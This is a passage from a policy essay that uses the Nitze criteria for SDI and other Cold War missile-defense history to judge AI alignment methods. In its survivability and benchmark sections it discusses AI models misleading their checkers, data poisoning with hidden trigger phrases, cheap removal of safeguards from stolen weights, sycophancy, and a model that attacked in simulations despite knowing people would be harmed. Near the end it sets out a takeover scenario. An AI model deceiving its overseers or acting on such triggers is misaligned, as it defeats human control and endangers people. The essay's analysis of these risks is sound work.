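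Others also left out the condition that the defense must work, perhaps because it seemed too obvious to mention. Talbott reported only the other two conditions in *Upsetting a Delicate Balance*, a Time article from shortly before the March 1985 arms talks. Nitze himself later did the same, according to *No Retirement, 1989–2004*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*.

Congress wrote the two conditions into law on 8 November 1985. Section 222 of *Public Law 99-145* (1985) barred the government from deploying any part of an SDI system until the president had certified in writing that the system was survivable and cost-effective at the margin. Congress then had to authorize the money in a later law. The act defined a survivable system as one that stayed effective enough to fulfill its mission under determined attack, so it indirectly restored Nitze's missing condition, effectiveness.

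The act also changed the cost condition slightly. Nitze's speech had been about the Soviet Union's incentives, while the act compared the cost of maintaining the defense with the cost of overcoming it. Nitze used the act's wording almost exactly in a June 1986 speech. Congress repealed section 222 on 10 February 1996, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* (2001).

### Killing the program or preventing a mistake

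Some of SDI's strongest supporters thought the criteria were meant to stop the program. *The Strategic Concept*, another chapter of the Nitze biography, quotes Daniel Graham, a retired general who led a lobbying group for missile defense, as saying that the criteria "were put in to kill—not to enhance—the prospects for SDI." General William Burns, who had served on one of Nitze's negotiating teams, replied that they were "a formula for killing an early, imprudent deployment" of a system nobody yet understood.

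Krepon's account in *Nitze's Strategic Concept* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) is closer to Graham's. Shultz and Nitze wanted deep cuts in nuclear weapons, and hard-liners in the administration were counting on ambitious defenses to block a deal. The hard-liners could not easily object to the criteria, which sounded like common sense, but the defenses they wanted could not meet them. Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, called the use of SDI to obtain cuts "the greatest sting operation in history."

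Nitze's memoir, as Costlow summarizes it, gives a milder explanation. Nitze thought American technology could not yet meet the cost condition, but that an unexpected breakthrough might change this and strengthen the American position in arms talks.

Graham and Burns may both have been right about the effect. A standard that no available system meets prevents early deployment, and it prevents all deployment if the technology never improves enough to meet it. Strict alignment criteria would probably cause the same dispute. A company that wanted to build superintelligence soon would see them as a ban, while the people who wrote them would say they only ruled out building it too early.

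### The cost-exchange ratio

The cost condition depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is the attacker's cost of adding to its force divided by the defender's cost of offsetting that addition. A ratio above 1 favors the defender. In the invented example below, each interceptor costs $10 million and the defender fires two at every object that might be a warhead.

| Attacker adds | Attacker pays | Defender needs | Defender pays | Ratio |
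|---|---|---|---|---|
| One missile with one warhead | $20 million | 2 interceptors | $20 million | 1 |
| One missile with three warheads | $30 million | 6 interceptors | $60 million | 0.5 |
| Ten decoys that look like warheads | $1 million | 20 interceptors | $200 million | 0.005 |

Halving the price of interceptors would double every ratio, which would help against missiles but make little difference against decoys. A sensor that could tell decoys from warheads would solve the decoy problem. The defender would buy it once, however many decoys the attacker added, so its cost would not count at the margin. A defense can therefore meet Nitze's cost condition even if its one-time equipment is extremely expensive.

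Estimates of the real ratio varied widely. McNamara's figures for Nike-X give ratios between 0.25 and 1.67. Kent, in *Thinking About America's Defense*, describes a 1960s study of American spending on defenses and other ways to limit the damage from a Soviet attack. It concluded that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such investment for less money with a larger attack.

By 1985 supporters of SDI thought the balance had changed. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* argued that the cost ratio was no longer a sound reason to oppose the program, because technology and costs change. It also cited a Soviet claim, which it considered extreme, that highly efficient countermeasures would cost only 1 or 2 percent as much as the shield. The Office of Technology Assessment studied the designs proposed for an early deployment and found major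 uncertainties about their cost, effectiveness and survivability, the subjects of Nitze's three conditions.

Costlow objects to treating the cost condition as a veto, because doing so assumes that an enemy knows the cost ratio, wants to pay for a response, can afford one and does not already expect to get through. Russian officials say their missiles can already defeat American defenses. No other major weapon has to pass such a test. The aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* cost about $13 billion, and a weapon that could sink it would surely cost far less.

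The carrier comparison misses part of Nitze's purpose. He wanted to know whether a shield would lead the Soviet Union to aim more warheads at American cities, and the price of sinking a ship has no bearing on that. Costlow's example of North Korea is stronger. If the United States stopped ten North Korean warheads headed for its cities, nobody would complain that the interceptors had cost more than the missiles. North Korea could not afford a long arms race, so the cost ratio matters much less there than with Russia or China.

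### Effectiveness on AI that does not exist yet

How effective a defense must be depends on how much harm each failure does. Talbott points out that the Royal Air Force won the Battle of Britain by shooting down a small fraction of the German bombers on each raid, whereas a shield that stopped 90 percent of nuclear warheads would still let through enough to devastate a country. An alignment method for superintelligence would have to meet a standard closer to the nuclear one, because a single escape might cause a catastrophe.

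The method would also have to work on AI as capable as the systems the state planned to use it on. SDI's planners had to consider the missiles the Soviet Union might have when the shield was ready, not just the ones it already had. Similarly, success with existing models is only indirect evidence that a method would work on far more capable ones.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how little a short record of success proves. If a method has worked n times in a row and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will work next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A method that has worked on three generations of AI would have an 80 percent chance of working on the fourth. It would need eight successes to reach 90 percent and 98 to reach 99 percent. A million clean tests of one model count as a single success, because the question is whether the method will work on the next model.

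The rule assumes that each generation is as hard to align as the last. If alignment gets harder as capability grows, 80 percent is too high. Researchers who understood why the method worked could justify more confidence, as engineers who understand bridges can trust a longer one before anyone crosses it.

### Survivability against the AI, saboteurs and thieves

Unlike a missile interceptor, an AI might try to defeat the method meant to align it. It could mislead the people who check it or influence the training of its successor, and more capable systems would be better at this. Nitze's first two conditions, effectiveness and survivability, are therefore hard to separate for alignment, because a method that cannot withstand pressure from the AI does not work.

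Ordinary development can also damage alignment. Developers often keep training a model on new tasks, and rewards for finishing a task by any means could weaken the behavior they taught it earlier. An alignment method would have to survive this training or be cheap enough to reapply afterward.

A rival could attack through data poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in a model's training data, much of which comes from the public internet. The examples could teach the model to follow hidden orders whenever a certain phrase appears. Without the phrase, the model would behave normally and pass its tests. A phrase of ten random letters has about 141 trillion possibilities, so a developer who tried a million every second would need about four and a half years to test them all.

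If the alignment method works by showing the model examples of good behavior, the saboteur could poison those examples too, and would not have to overcome the method directly. Developers can reduce the danger by controlling where their data comes from or by looking for hidden triggers in a model's internal workings. A poisoned model is like a missile shield with an off switch that only the enemy knows about and could wait years to use.

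Theft creates a different problem. Someone who steals a model's weights can retrain them, and removing a model's refusal to help with harmful requests usually costs very little with current methods. The owner's copy remains as safe as before, but the thief then has an unaligned one. A missile shield has no such weakness, since stealing its plans might help an enemy get past it but would not create any new warheads.

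Reagan's directive was mainly about whether a vulnerable shield would invite an attack. An alignment method is harder to destroy than an SDI satellite, because its owner can copy it and store it in many places. But the AI project that uses the method is much easier to attack. If a government announced that it would apply a breakthrough to a far more capable system in a year, rivals would have a year to attack its data centers. The government could shorten this period by preparing in secret, but rivals who discovered the preparations might be more alarmed than if it had announced them.

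### The cost of keeping a stronger AI aligned

Applied literally to alignment, Nitze's cost condition requires that keeping the next, stronger system aligned cost less than building it. AI researchers call the extra cost of making a system safe the "alignment tax." It includes money and computing power spent on alignment, the time it takes, and any useful abilities the developer gives up.

A cost ratio of 1 matters in missile defense because two governments are spending against each other, whereas in AI the same developer pays for both capability and alignment. If alignment costs 90 percent as much as building the system, it passes the literal test, but the developer pays almost twice as much per system as a rival that skips alignment. A developer with no competitors might reasonably spend three times as much on alignment as on building the system.

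In a race, the time that alignment adds may matter most. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a careless rival and both can build a new generation every four months. If alignment adds 30 percent to the developer's time, the developer loses 1.2 months per generation and its whole lead after five generations.

Passing the cost test would also affect the AI race differently from the arms race. Nitze hoped that a defense that was cheap to expand would persuade the Soviet Union to stop adding missiles. A cheap alignment method would not discourage anyone from building stronger AI. Developers would be less tempted to skip alignment, because doing so would save little, but they would also have one less reason to wait. The race could become safer but faster.

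### A hypothetical breakthrough

Suppose a government announces a method for training AI systems to accept correction reliably. The method has worked on three successive generations of models, and a million tests of the third found no serious failures. Aligning the first generation cost 15 percent as much as building it, and the figure rose to 20 percent for the second and 27 percent for the third. The government now plans to skip a generation and use the method on the fifth.

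| Condition | What the government has shown | Evidence that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Success on three weaker generations | Success on the fourth, as predicted in advance, including on models in which outsiders had hidden flaws |
| Survivable | Nothing | Outsiders fail to plant a lasting trigger or to remove alignment cheaply from a stolen copy |
| Cost-effective at the margin | Costs of 15, 20 and 27 percent | A percentage that stops rising, with delays and failed attempts included |

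If a method that fails on the fourth generation would also fail on the fifth, Laplace's rule puts the chance of success on the fifth at 67 percent. With the payoffs of the earlier race game, a state that raced alone at those odds would expect to lose about 17. If the state first tested the method on the fourth generation and it worked, the chance of success on the fifth would rise to 83 percent, and the state would expect to gain about 4. Testing on the fourth generation first only makes sense if that generation is still too weak for a failure to be catastrophic.

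To test survivability, the government could let an outside team secretly poison the data for a trial run. Government researchers would then have to find the trigger or show that the model ignored it. In a second test, another team could receive the model's weights and a budget of 1 percent of the original training cost. The alignment method would pass if that team could not remove the alignment. Current methods would probably fail the second test.

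The method passes the literal cost test, since 27 percent is well below 100. But its relative cost has been rising by about a third each generation. If this continued, alignment would cost 47 percent as much as building the fifth generation, 84 percent for the seventh and 112 percent for the eighth. The government could truthfully say that its method was cost-effective at the margin even if it was on course to stop being so.

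Another useful test comes from Section 223 of the 1985 act, in which the U.S. Congress ordered the secretary of defense to report on how potential enemies would probably respond to SDI. A similar report on the alignment method would need to consider whether rivals would speed up their own work, sabotage the project or try to copy the method. Even a method that passed all three technical tests could start a race if the government had not considered those responses.

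If a missile shield failed Nitze's test, the United States would not deploy it and would continue to rely on retaliation. An alignment method that failed would usually still be worth using on existing AI, because weak safeguards are better than none if nobody mistakes them for strong ones. The government should instead hold back the stronger AI. Costlow's argument against a cost veto supports this, since a valuable goal can justify an expensive defense but not building a system that the defense cannot handle.

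### Who controls the offense

Nitze's cost condition was meant to influence an enemy. The Soviet Union decided how many missiles to build, and the United States could only make building more a bad investment. But Georgi Arbatov, who ran a Soviet institute for the study of the United States, told Time, "we will be obliged to build new nuclear weapons, and more of them."

With alignment, the challenge comes mostly from the growth of the developer's own AI. A developer that lacks the resources to align the next system can decide not to build it yet, whereas a missile defender could not order the other side to stop adding warheads. The condition therefore works better as a limit on how fast the developer builds new systems than as a way to discourage a rival.

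A developer has limited control over its own speed. Fear of a rival could push it to build before its alignment method was ready. In an intelligence recursion, people might no longer set the pace. The developer would then be more like a missile defender, facing a challenge that grew whether or not the developer wanted it to.

Data poisoning fits Nitze's idea much better, because a rival chooses to do it and can respond to costs. Suppose a rival can plant poisoned text on the internet for $1 million, and the developer must spend $100 million screening its data to catch it. The cost-exchange ratio is 0.01, nearly as bad as for the decoys in the missile example, so the rival has a strong incentive to plant more. If researchers found a reliable way to detect any hidden trigger in a finished model, the developer could use it no matter how much text the rival had poisoned, and the rival would gain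 nothing by adding more.

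## Defenses that can attack and alignment methods that add capability

The Nitze criteria did not cover whether a shield's weapons could also be used to attack. Soviet negotiators complained that SDI's weapons could be, and called them "space-strike arms." An alignment method can likewise add capability as well as protect its owner, because an AI that reliably follows instructions is both safer and more useful.

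### Space-strike arms

When arms talks opened in Geneva in March 1985, the American negotiator Edward Ifft reported that the Soviets put "heavy stress" on banning these weapons, according to *The Strategic Concept*. The CIA's 1986 paper *Soviet Proposals to Restrict SDI Activities* says the Soviet definition covered every weapon based in space, and any weapon on land, at sea or in the air that could strike an object in orbit. The definition depended on a weapon's location and reach, so an interceptor satellite counted even if its owner wanted it only for defense.

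At first the Soviet Union wanted to ban scientific research on such weapons too. By the spring of 1986 it had dropped that demand and split the ban into three proposals. One would have stopped work on space-based missile defenses before anyone built a model, another would have banned anti-satellite weapons, and the third would have banned space weapons that could hit targets in the air or on the ground. The CIA noted that the three proposals together covered everything in the original ban.

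The charge was partly propaganda. A Western diplomat told the Los Angeles Times (1985) that the issue was "phony," because the Soviet Union had done the same kind of research for years. It had also tested orbital interceptors since the late 1960s (West, 2026, *U.S. Weapons in Orbit*). But Soviet hypocrisy doesn't change what the American weapons could have done.

Satellites would have been the easiest targets for weapons designed to shoot down rising missiles. A missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, while a satellite follows a predictable path for years, so a weapon that could hit the missile could probably hit the satellite too. A shield in orbit could therefore attack a rival's shield. The Office of Technology Assessment listed attacks on the defender's satellites, including with lasers and other directed-energy weapons, among the countermeasures to a defense against rising missiles.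 If both superpowers had put shields in orbit, the one that fired first might have destroyed the other's and kept its own. Shields on the ground, out of each other's reach, would not have created this reason to strike first.

### Lasers aimed at cities

In May 1985 Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, of the California firm R&D Associates, examined whether lasers like those under development for SDI could start massive fires in cities. They warned that almost every statement in their seven-page paper needed further study, and they did not compare the cost with that of other weapons. Opponents of SDI in several countries used the paper anyway.

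The idea depends on how much more energy it takes to destroy a missile than to start a fire. *President Reagan's Foolish Strategic Offense Initiative*, a 1986 opinion article in The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, said that burning through an unprotected missile takes about 120 times the energy needed to ignite typical building materials. At that ratio, a system with just enough energy to destroy the Soviet Union's roughly 1,400 land-based long-range missiles at the time could start about 168,000 fires. *SDI, a Two-Edged Sword*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, estimated more than a million fires in 12 hours, compared with about 6,400 on an ordinary day in the United States. A million fires would take about six times as much energy as destroying the missiles, but the lasers would have half a day to deliver it instead of a few minutes.

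A laser might therefore have become dangerous to cities before it could defend against missiles. In 1987 a study group of the American Physical Society found that directed-energy weapons would have to improve by factors of 100 to a million or more, according to The Scientist's *APS*. If the only shortfall were in the energy reaching the target, a laser 100 times too weak to destroy a missile could still set a building on fire, but one a million times too weak could not.

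The Los Angeles Times article conceded that the atmosphere would absorb the light of many of the proposed space lasers. The exception was a powerful ground-based laser that would bounce its beam off mirrors in orbit, since a beam that can go up through the atmosphere can also come down. The article also said that the 450-pound rocket needed to drive an 11-pound interceptor into a missile could be redesigned to send 200 pounds or more down to Earth, where it could hit an aircraft, a building or a radar with the force of a large meteorite.

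Samuel Cohen, a defense consultant known as the father of the neutron bomb, rejected the charge in the Heritage Foundation's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1988). He argued that clouds would weaken a laser, and that it would be ridiculous for a country already at war to wait for good weather. He added that the Soviet Union could bury or harden its most important targets, or protect them with mirrors. A weapon falling from orbit, he argued, would lose accuracy to air drag and need a very different guidance system from an interceptor's. His main argument was that a country with nuclear missiles already had a much more effective way to burn cities.

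That last point was strong as long as the missiles existed. The Los Angeles Times article said space weapons would add little in a world with tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, but would matter far more if most of those warheads disappeared at about the time SDI was ready. Nitze's long-term plan was to make deep cuts in nuclear weapons while building defenses, so the shield's offensive uses would have become important just as the plan succeeded.

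Cohen also conceded that lasers and high-speed projectiles in orbit could be very useful in a regional war, against aircraft, battlefield missiles and command centers. One of the Soviet proposals covered such targets in the air and on the ground. Cohen disagreed with Moscow mainly over whether these weapons could threaten Soviet cities and missile silos. On the evidence of the 1980s, he was probably right that they would be much less effective for that than nuclear weapons.

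### Golden Dome and a Chinese interceptor

Golden Dome has revived the part of the charge about weapons in orbit. Its planned interceptors are satellites that would ram missiles while the missiles' engines were still burning. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) describes an SDI design called Brilliant Pebbles as "more or less the Golden Dome program under consideration now."

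China and Russia accused the program of turning space into "an arena for armed confrontation" in their *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Later that month, according to Air University (2025), a Chinese spokesperson said the program violated a core principle of the Outer Space Treaty, the peaceful use of space. The treaty is narrower than that. West notes that it bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit but not conventional ones. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, expects other countries to see the interceptors as possible anti-satellite weapons. *US Golden Dome Project Turns Space Into Battlefield* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a military expert who thinks the United States may next put missiles and lasers in space.

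The 2025 statement does not include the calculations about burning cities, and an interceptor that rams its target could not start fires the way a laser might. But Golden Dome is in one respect more openly offensive than SDI was, because Trump's order also calls for ways to defeat missiles before launch, as Lamb and Grego (2026) point out in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*. Destroying a rival's missiles on the ground is a counterforce strike. China and Russia objected to this part of the plan again in 2026, according to The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans*.

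China now faces the same accusation. In October 2026 it fired a weapon from an orbiting satellite at a missile launched from Earth, according to The Straits Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026). It is unclear whether the weapon hit. *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor* (Trevithick, 2026) relays a report that American officials also see the technology as a threat to their satellites. *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome* (Novelly, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's complaint that China is developing weapons that threaten American security. A few weeks before the test, the United States had acknowledged for the first time that it had weapons in orbit, without saying what they could do. Each government calls its own interceptors defensive but treats the other's as a danger.

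### Human feedback and useful chatbots

The offensive uses of a shield are side effects, and engineers could at least try to design around them. In alignment research the gain in usefulness is much closer to the purpose. The clearest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers developed partly as a safety method. In its usual form it works like this:

1. People compare several answers that a model has given to the same request and say which they prefer.
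2. Developers train a separate scoring model to predict those preferences.
3. They train the original model to give answers that the scoring model rates highly.

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017, saw it as a first step toward alignment. In his view, the simplest plausible way to align an AI is to have people judge its actions and train it toward the ones they rate highly. Developers needed to get that working before they could study its failures, such as an AI doing things that merely look good to the people judging it.

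The method turned out to have great commercial value. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback, to those of the original, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and the original had 175 billion. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and having more of them usually makes it more capable. Human feedback more than made up for the difference in size, at least on the kinds of request that people rated. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way and released it at the end of that year. Within two months it had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

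Critics concluded that safety researchers had helped to start a race. Christiano (2023) responded in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought that training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and people had not noticed how good language models had become. He argued that people would soon have noticed anyway, and that holding RLHF back would have made the surprise later and larger, leaving less time to study the problems of capable systems. He guessed that his own work in those years had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

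One critic replied that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI capabilities as a $10 billion investment. Another commenter pointed to Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which appeared to have had a cheaper kind of training and behaved so badly that the commenter called it "economically unviable." That is only one case, and the account of Sydney's training was a guess. The two sides disagreed less than it seemed, because if total investment in AI in 2023 was $200–500 billion, as the critic supposed, an extra $10 billion was 2 to 5 percent. By another estimate in the discussion, that might have brought human-level AI forward by one or two weeks.

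Both sides agreed that human feedback makes AI more useful but disagreed about how much that mattered. Losing a few weeks matters little if the research later helps to align much more powerful systems. But a government deciding whether to race cares about what its AI can do for it, and a method that makes a small model preferable to one 135 times its size changes that a great deal.

### What safety benchmarks measure

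If alignment and capability are this closely connected, developers may have trouble telling progress in one from progress in the other. Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to measure the problem in *Safetywashing* (2024). They collected dozens of language models' scores on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge, and used them to calculate one general capability score for each model. This score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the chat models' test results. They then checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability. A correlation of 100 percent would mean identical rankings, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety benchmark.

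| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Its answers fit human preferences, as judged by other AI models | 79% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users prefer its answers to another model's | 62% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats different groups of people alike in decisions | 33% |
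| MACHIAVELLI | It behaves ethically in text adventure games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the answer the user prefers | −67% |

For comparison, math scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 82 percent. The standard capability tests had an average correlation of 68 percent with one another. By that measure, benchmarks of alignment with human preferences were largely capability tests. Ren and colleagues warned that a company could present a bigger model as a safety advance, a practice they called "safetywashing."

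The results do not establish that alignment training makes models more capable. The correlation across models could arise because larger models give better answers, whatever their developers did about safety. The models were also far weaker than today's. The finding still matters for the analogy because it suggests how a state could wrongly believe it had made an alignment breakthrough. Its models' scores on some of the usual tests might rise after a larger training run, and officials might take this as evidence that they could now control a more powerful system.

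The negative figures point the other way. More capable models were better at knowing what is right, but they were also more inclined to flatter their users. In simulations, Claude Mythos 5 showed a much more serious gap between knowledge and behavior. It often attacked when it could say, if asked, that real people would be harmed, so whatever made it capable enough to be valuable had not made it act on what it knew.

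### Alignment as guidance

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued in 2023 that anyone who wanted to win the AI race should invest much more in alignment. He reasoned that people would not let a company deploy a system with, say, a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity, so the use of very advanced AI could well be limited by the developer's ability to align it. The alignment method would also have to work clearly enough for people to broadly agree that it did, because an ambiguous result could stop a deployment.

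Aschenbrenner expected public alarm to stop deployment, but it has not done so yet. Anthropic kept releasing more capable models in 2026 after raising its own risk rating, and its competitors kept releasing them too. However, he was writing about superhuman systems. The models of 2026 have been useful enough, and their failures small enough, for customers to accept imperfect alignment.

The difference arises because the more harm an AI could do, the more its value depends on control. If an AI brings its user a gain G when it behaves and a loss L when it does not, it is worth using when the chance that it behaves is above L/(L + G). A coding assistant that saves an hour when it works and wastes two when it fails is worth using if it works more than two-thirds of the time. In the earlier race game, the threshold was 80 percent. If the loss from losing control were 1,000 instead of 100, it would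 be almost 98 percent.

The Center for AI Policy's *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024) argues that a misaligned AI is "just as useless as a misaligned nuclear missile," because its owner must be able to point it in the right direction. An AI told to break into an enemy's servers might break into its owner's instead.

In this comparison, alignment corresponds to a missile's guidance system. Guidance adds no explosive power, but it affects how much damage the warhead does to its target. The pressure of a nuclear blast on a missile silo depends roughly on the warhead's yield divided by the cube of its distance from the silo, so landing twice as close has the same effect as multiplying the yield by eight. Training on human feedback had a similar effect when it led people to prefer a small model to a very large one. It did not give the small model everything the larger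 one knew, just as better guidance does not increase a missile's range.

If alignment only protects a state from its own AI, the danger to a rival is that the state will lose its fear of that AI and act more boldly. This assumes the fear was restraining it. If alignment also works like missile guidance, it makes the AI a more effective tool, and the rival has reason to worry even if the state was never afraid. Cold War planners such as McNamara likewise worried about accurate Soviet missiles without needing a theory of what the Soviets feared.

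The comparison between alignment and missile guidance has weaknesses too. A badly guided missile lands in the wrong place and can do nothing more, whereas a misaligned AI could pursue its own aims and resist correction. Alignment therefore protects the AI's owner from something much worse than a miss, and in this respect it is more like a missile shield. It also protects the rival from an escaped AI. The nearest equivalent in guidance is that an accurate missile is less likely to kill people far from its target, but this does not protect the people at the target.

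### Refusal and shutdown

Some safety methods restrain an AI without making it better at anything. Ren and colleagues cite techniques that made models much harder to attack without necessarily making them more capable in general. If most alignment methods worked this way, the guidance comparison would be much weaker.

Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, such as help with a biological weapon. Reliable refusal gives the model no new abilities, and a model that also refuses harmless requests is less useful. But refusal mostly restrains customers, and a government could keep a copy that refused nothing. Refusal also makes it safer to offer a model to millions of people, much as a lock makes a warhead safer to station abroad without adding to its power.

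Reliable shutdown, the ability to stop an AI whatever it is doing, is a purer restraint and the closest match to a missile shield. It adds nothing to what the AI can do, but it reduces the harm the AI's owner expects if things go wrong. Suppose a state in the race game has a 70 percent chance of keeping control of its AI. If it races alone, it can expect to lose 12.5, so it holds back. If a shutdown method would stop half of all escapes before they did any harm, the state would expect to gain 2.5 and might race, although its AI is no more capable than before.

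As with other alignment methods, the rival would be safer in one way, because an AI that its owner can stop is less dangerous to everyone. If the attempt were certain to happen, shutdown would cut the rival's expected loss from 47.5 to 32.5. But the rival would have lost nothing if the state had kept holding back.

Restraints that bind the owner have the opposite effect. Delaney's proposed rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments, a refusal method of this kind, would make winning the race less valuable. Like the smaller prize that Fearon expects, it would therefore raise the confidence a state needs before racing is worthwhile. A state trying to win would have good reason to develop shutdown, which makes an attempt less risky, but little reason to adopt the rule unless its rivals accepted the same one.

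## Sharing the defense or limiting it by treaty

Rivals can also deal with a dangerous defense by agreement. One side could share its defense with the other, as Ronald Reagan offered to do with SDI, or both could agree to largely give it up, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the ABM Treaty. Alignment is better suited to sharing than a missile shield was, and much less suited to a ban.

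### Reagan's offer

In an October 1984 debate, Reagan said the United States could give its missile defense technology to the Soviet Union, and that both countries could then get rid of their nuclear weapons. His opponent, Walter Mondale, objected to giving an adversary America's most advanced technology.

The White House promised much less in its May 1985 directive on SDI. The United States would consult Moscow about deploying defenses but would not give it a veto, and it hoped the two governments would "jointly manage a transition" to a balance that relied more on defense. The directive did not commit Washington to sharing any technology.

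Reagan repeated the offer when he met Gorbachev at Reykjavik in October 1986. According to the American *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), he told Gorbachev on the first afternoon that they agreed that the most urgent goal was reducing offensive weapons, but he still wanted to keep SDI. He compared it to the gas masks that countries kept after banning poison gas, and said that the United States would share it. Gorbachev replied that sharing SDI would be "a second American revolution" and that he could not take the offer seriously, because the Americans would not even share oil equipment, machine tools or dairy equipment.

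In the *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), Reagan's last offer is a promise not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years while continuing the research, development and testing it permitted. Gorbachev wanted SDI confined to the laboratory for that period. According to the introduction to *President Reagan Answers Questions about the Iceland Summit*, the two men had come close to agreeing to eliminate all their nuclear weapons before the talks stalled on this point.

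Gorbachev had good reasons for his disbelief. Reagan was offering a shield that did not exist. Under his own directive, the first decisions about developing one were expected in the early 1990s, and he would leave office in January 1989, so a later president would have had to keep the promise. The shield's sensors, lasers and computers would have had many other military uses. A full set of plans would also have helped Soviet engineers find the shield's weak points, which gave any American president a reason to withhold some of the plans.

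Interest in a shared defense continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. In January 1992, Russian president Boris Yeltsin proposed that Russia and the United States build a global defense together. They held talks that year, but the talks did not lead to a joint shield.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

An American attempt to spread a different kind of protection had caused much less trouble. A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working without a code. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy decided to buy these locks for all the nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those assigned to American forces, according to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). He did so because officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a deranged soldier might try to fire one, according to documents published by the National Security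 Archive.

The Kennedy administration was also ready to discuss the locks with Moscow, and John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, described them in a public speech in December 1962. A Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could have started a war that destroyed the United States, so a lock on a Soviet weapon protected Americans too, without helping the Soviet Union survive American retaliation. American policy still follows this reasoning. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes the United States as competing with Russia and China while trying to cooperate with both on nuclear risks, because the potential harm is so great.

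The planned locks also gave Kennedy less reason to withhold nuclear weapons from NATO allies. He had stopped sending the weapons until there were plans to install locks on them. An alignment method could similarly give its owner, and any rival that received it, less reason for restraint with AI.

### Giving away an alignment method

A government deciding whether to share an alignment method is in much the same position as Kennedy was with the locks on nuclear weapons. Sharing the method makes the rival's AI less likely to escape and harm everyone, whereas sharing a missile shield weakens the giver's own ability to retaliate. A rival's shield could help the giver only by stopping a missile the giver had launched by accident, which is a small benefit compared with the loss of a deterrent.

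The earlier race game gives a rough idea of the value of sharing. A state with a 90 percent chance of controlling its AI expected to lose 21.25 against a rival with a 60 percent chance. If the state shares its method before the race, it expects to lose only 10, because a rival that wins is then much less likely to cause a catastrophe.

Sharing the method can also start a race. Without it, the rival would hold back if the owner visibly did, and both would get 0. With it, the rival would expect to gain 12.5 by racing alone, so both states would race and each would expect to lose 10. If sharing always led to a race, the owner should share only if it thought the chance of a race without sharing was above about 47 percent. The owner could do better by sharing the method in exchange for an agreement to hold back, if the rival kept the agreement.

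Some of Gorbachev's doubts would not apply to sharing an alignment method. Reagan could only promise a future shield, whereas a laboratory can publish a method the day it is ready, and researchers in other countries can try it on their own models. But a rival might suspect that the method contained a hidden flaw, since sharing it would be a good way to plant one, and testing would reduce that suspicion without removing it.

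Gorbachev's complaint about machine tools would still apply, because a shared alignment method could also make the rival's AI more useful, as training on human feedback did for chatbots. In 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Officials who worry about selling chips would probably worry about sharing such a method too, and Beijing might doubt an offer to share it.

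*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) examines whether joint research in a given area would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give the other side an opportunity to do harm. It finds that research on verification, meaning ways to check what AI developers are doing, and shared protocols for safe development may be suitable for cooperation. Neither would by itself align a powerful AI, so the research that rivals can share most safely would do more to support a treaty than to replace one.

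### More owners of powerful AI

Some writers on AI safety think that a working alignment method would be dangerous even if everyone had it. They reason as follows:

1. The first very capable AI systems will probably do what the people in charge of them want.
2. None of those people will stop everyone else from building similar systems, because an attempt could fail or lead to a nuclear war.
3. The number of owners therefore grows.
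4. Eventually one of them orders an AI to hide, improve itself and take over before anyone else does.

The danger grows quickly with the number of owners. If each owner independently has a 1 percent chance of giving such an order in any year, the chance that at least one does is 2 percent with two owners, 9 percent with nine and 63 percent with 100. Nine states have nuclear weapons today and have so far avoided nuclear war with one another, but deterrence among 100 is untested.

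One objection is that the second and fourth steps conflict. If the first owner to attack can defeat all the others, the first owner of such an AI could also have stopped anyone else from getting one. The usual reply is that an attack might be possible but so bloody that only a reckless owner might carry it out. This reply is convincing up to a point, but it means that the danger depends on how easy it is to win by striking first. Defenders would have powerful AI too, and it might advise them to cooperate.

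The argument is much stronger against publishing an alignment method than against giving it to one rival. China already has advanced AI laboratories, so giving it an American method would make its AI safer without adding another country that has advanced AI. Publication would give the method to everyone. McNaughton could describe weapon locks in public because a lock is useless to someone without a bomb, but anyone can download a fairly capable AI model. Building a much more powerful model would still require chips, so limits on chips would make publication safer.

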